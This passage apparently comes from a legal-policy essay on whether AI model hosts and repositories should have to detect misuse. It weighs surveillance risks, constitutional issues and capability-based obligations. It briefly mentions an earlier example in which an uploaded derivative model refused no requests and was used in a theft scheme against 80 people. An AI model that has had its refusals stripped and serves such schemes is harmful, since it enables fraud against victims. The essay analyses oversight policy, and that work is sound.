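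The most serious objection to requiring hosts to detect misuse is that it would encourage surveillance. If hosts faced large fines for missing abuse, they would have good reason to store and scan every prompt, including medical questions and conversations between lawyers and clients. In the United States, a duty to search could also make prosecutions harder. Courts often admit evidence that a company found through voluntary checks, but if a law required the search, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant.

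Rules for repositories also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. For a repository, those protections could mean narrow grounds for removal, quick decisions and access to a court. Without them, a repository that fears liability might remove legitimate research along with dangerous models.

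A duty would also favour large companies, since small hosts would pay more per customer to comply. Some large companies might welcome it for that reason. But exempting small hosts would draw abusers to them, and a small company can run a dangerous model just as well as a large one. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do. A host that offers only small models of little use to attackers could have almost no obligations, while any host of a model that can attack company networks would have to meet the full standard.

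At a minimum, that standard could reasonably require providers to test uploaded derivatives, verify the customers who use the most dangerous models, investigate credible reports promptly and keep enough records to do so. It doesn't need to require reading everyone's prompts. In the example, the provider would have learned from the test that the derivative didn't refuse any requests, and it would have had to look at the account when the first victim complained. It might still have failed to prevent the first thefts, but it would have had little excuse for letting the scheme reach all 80 people.
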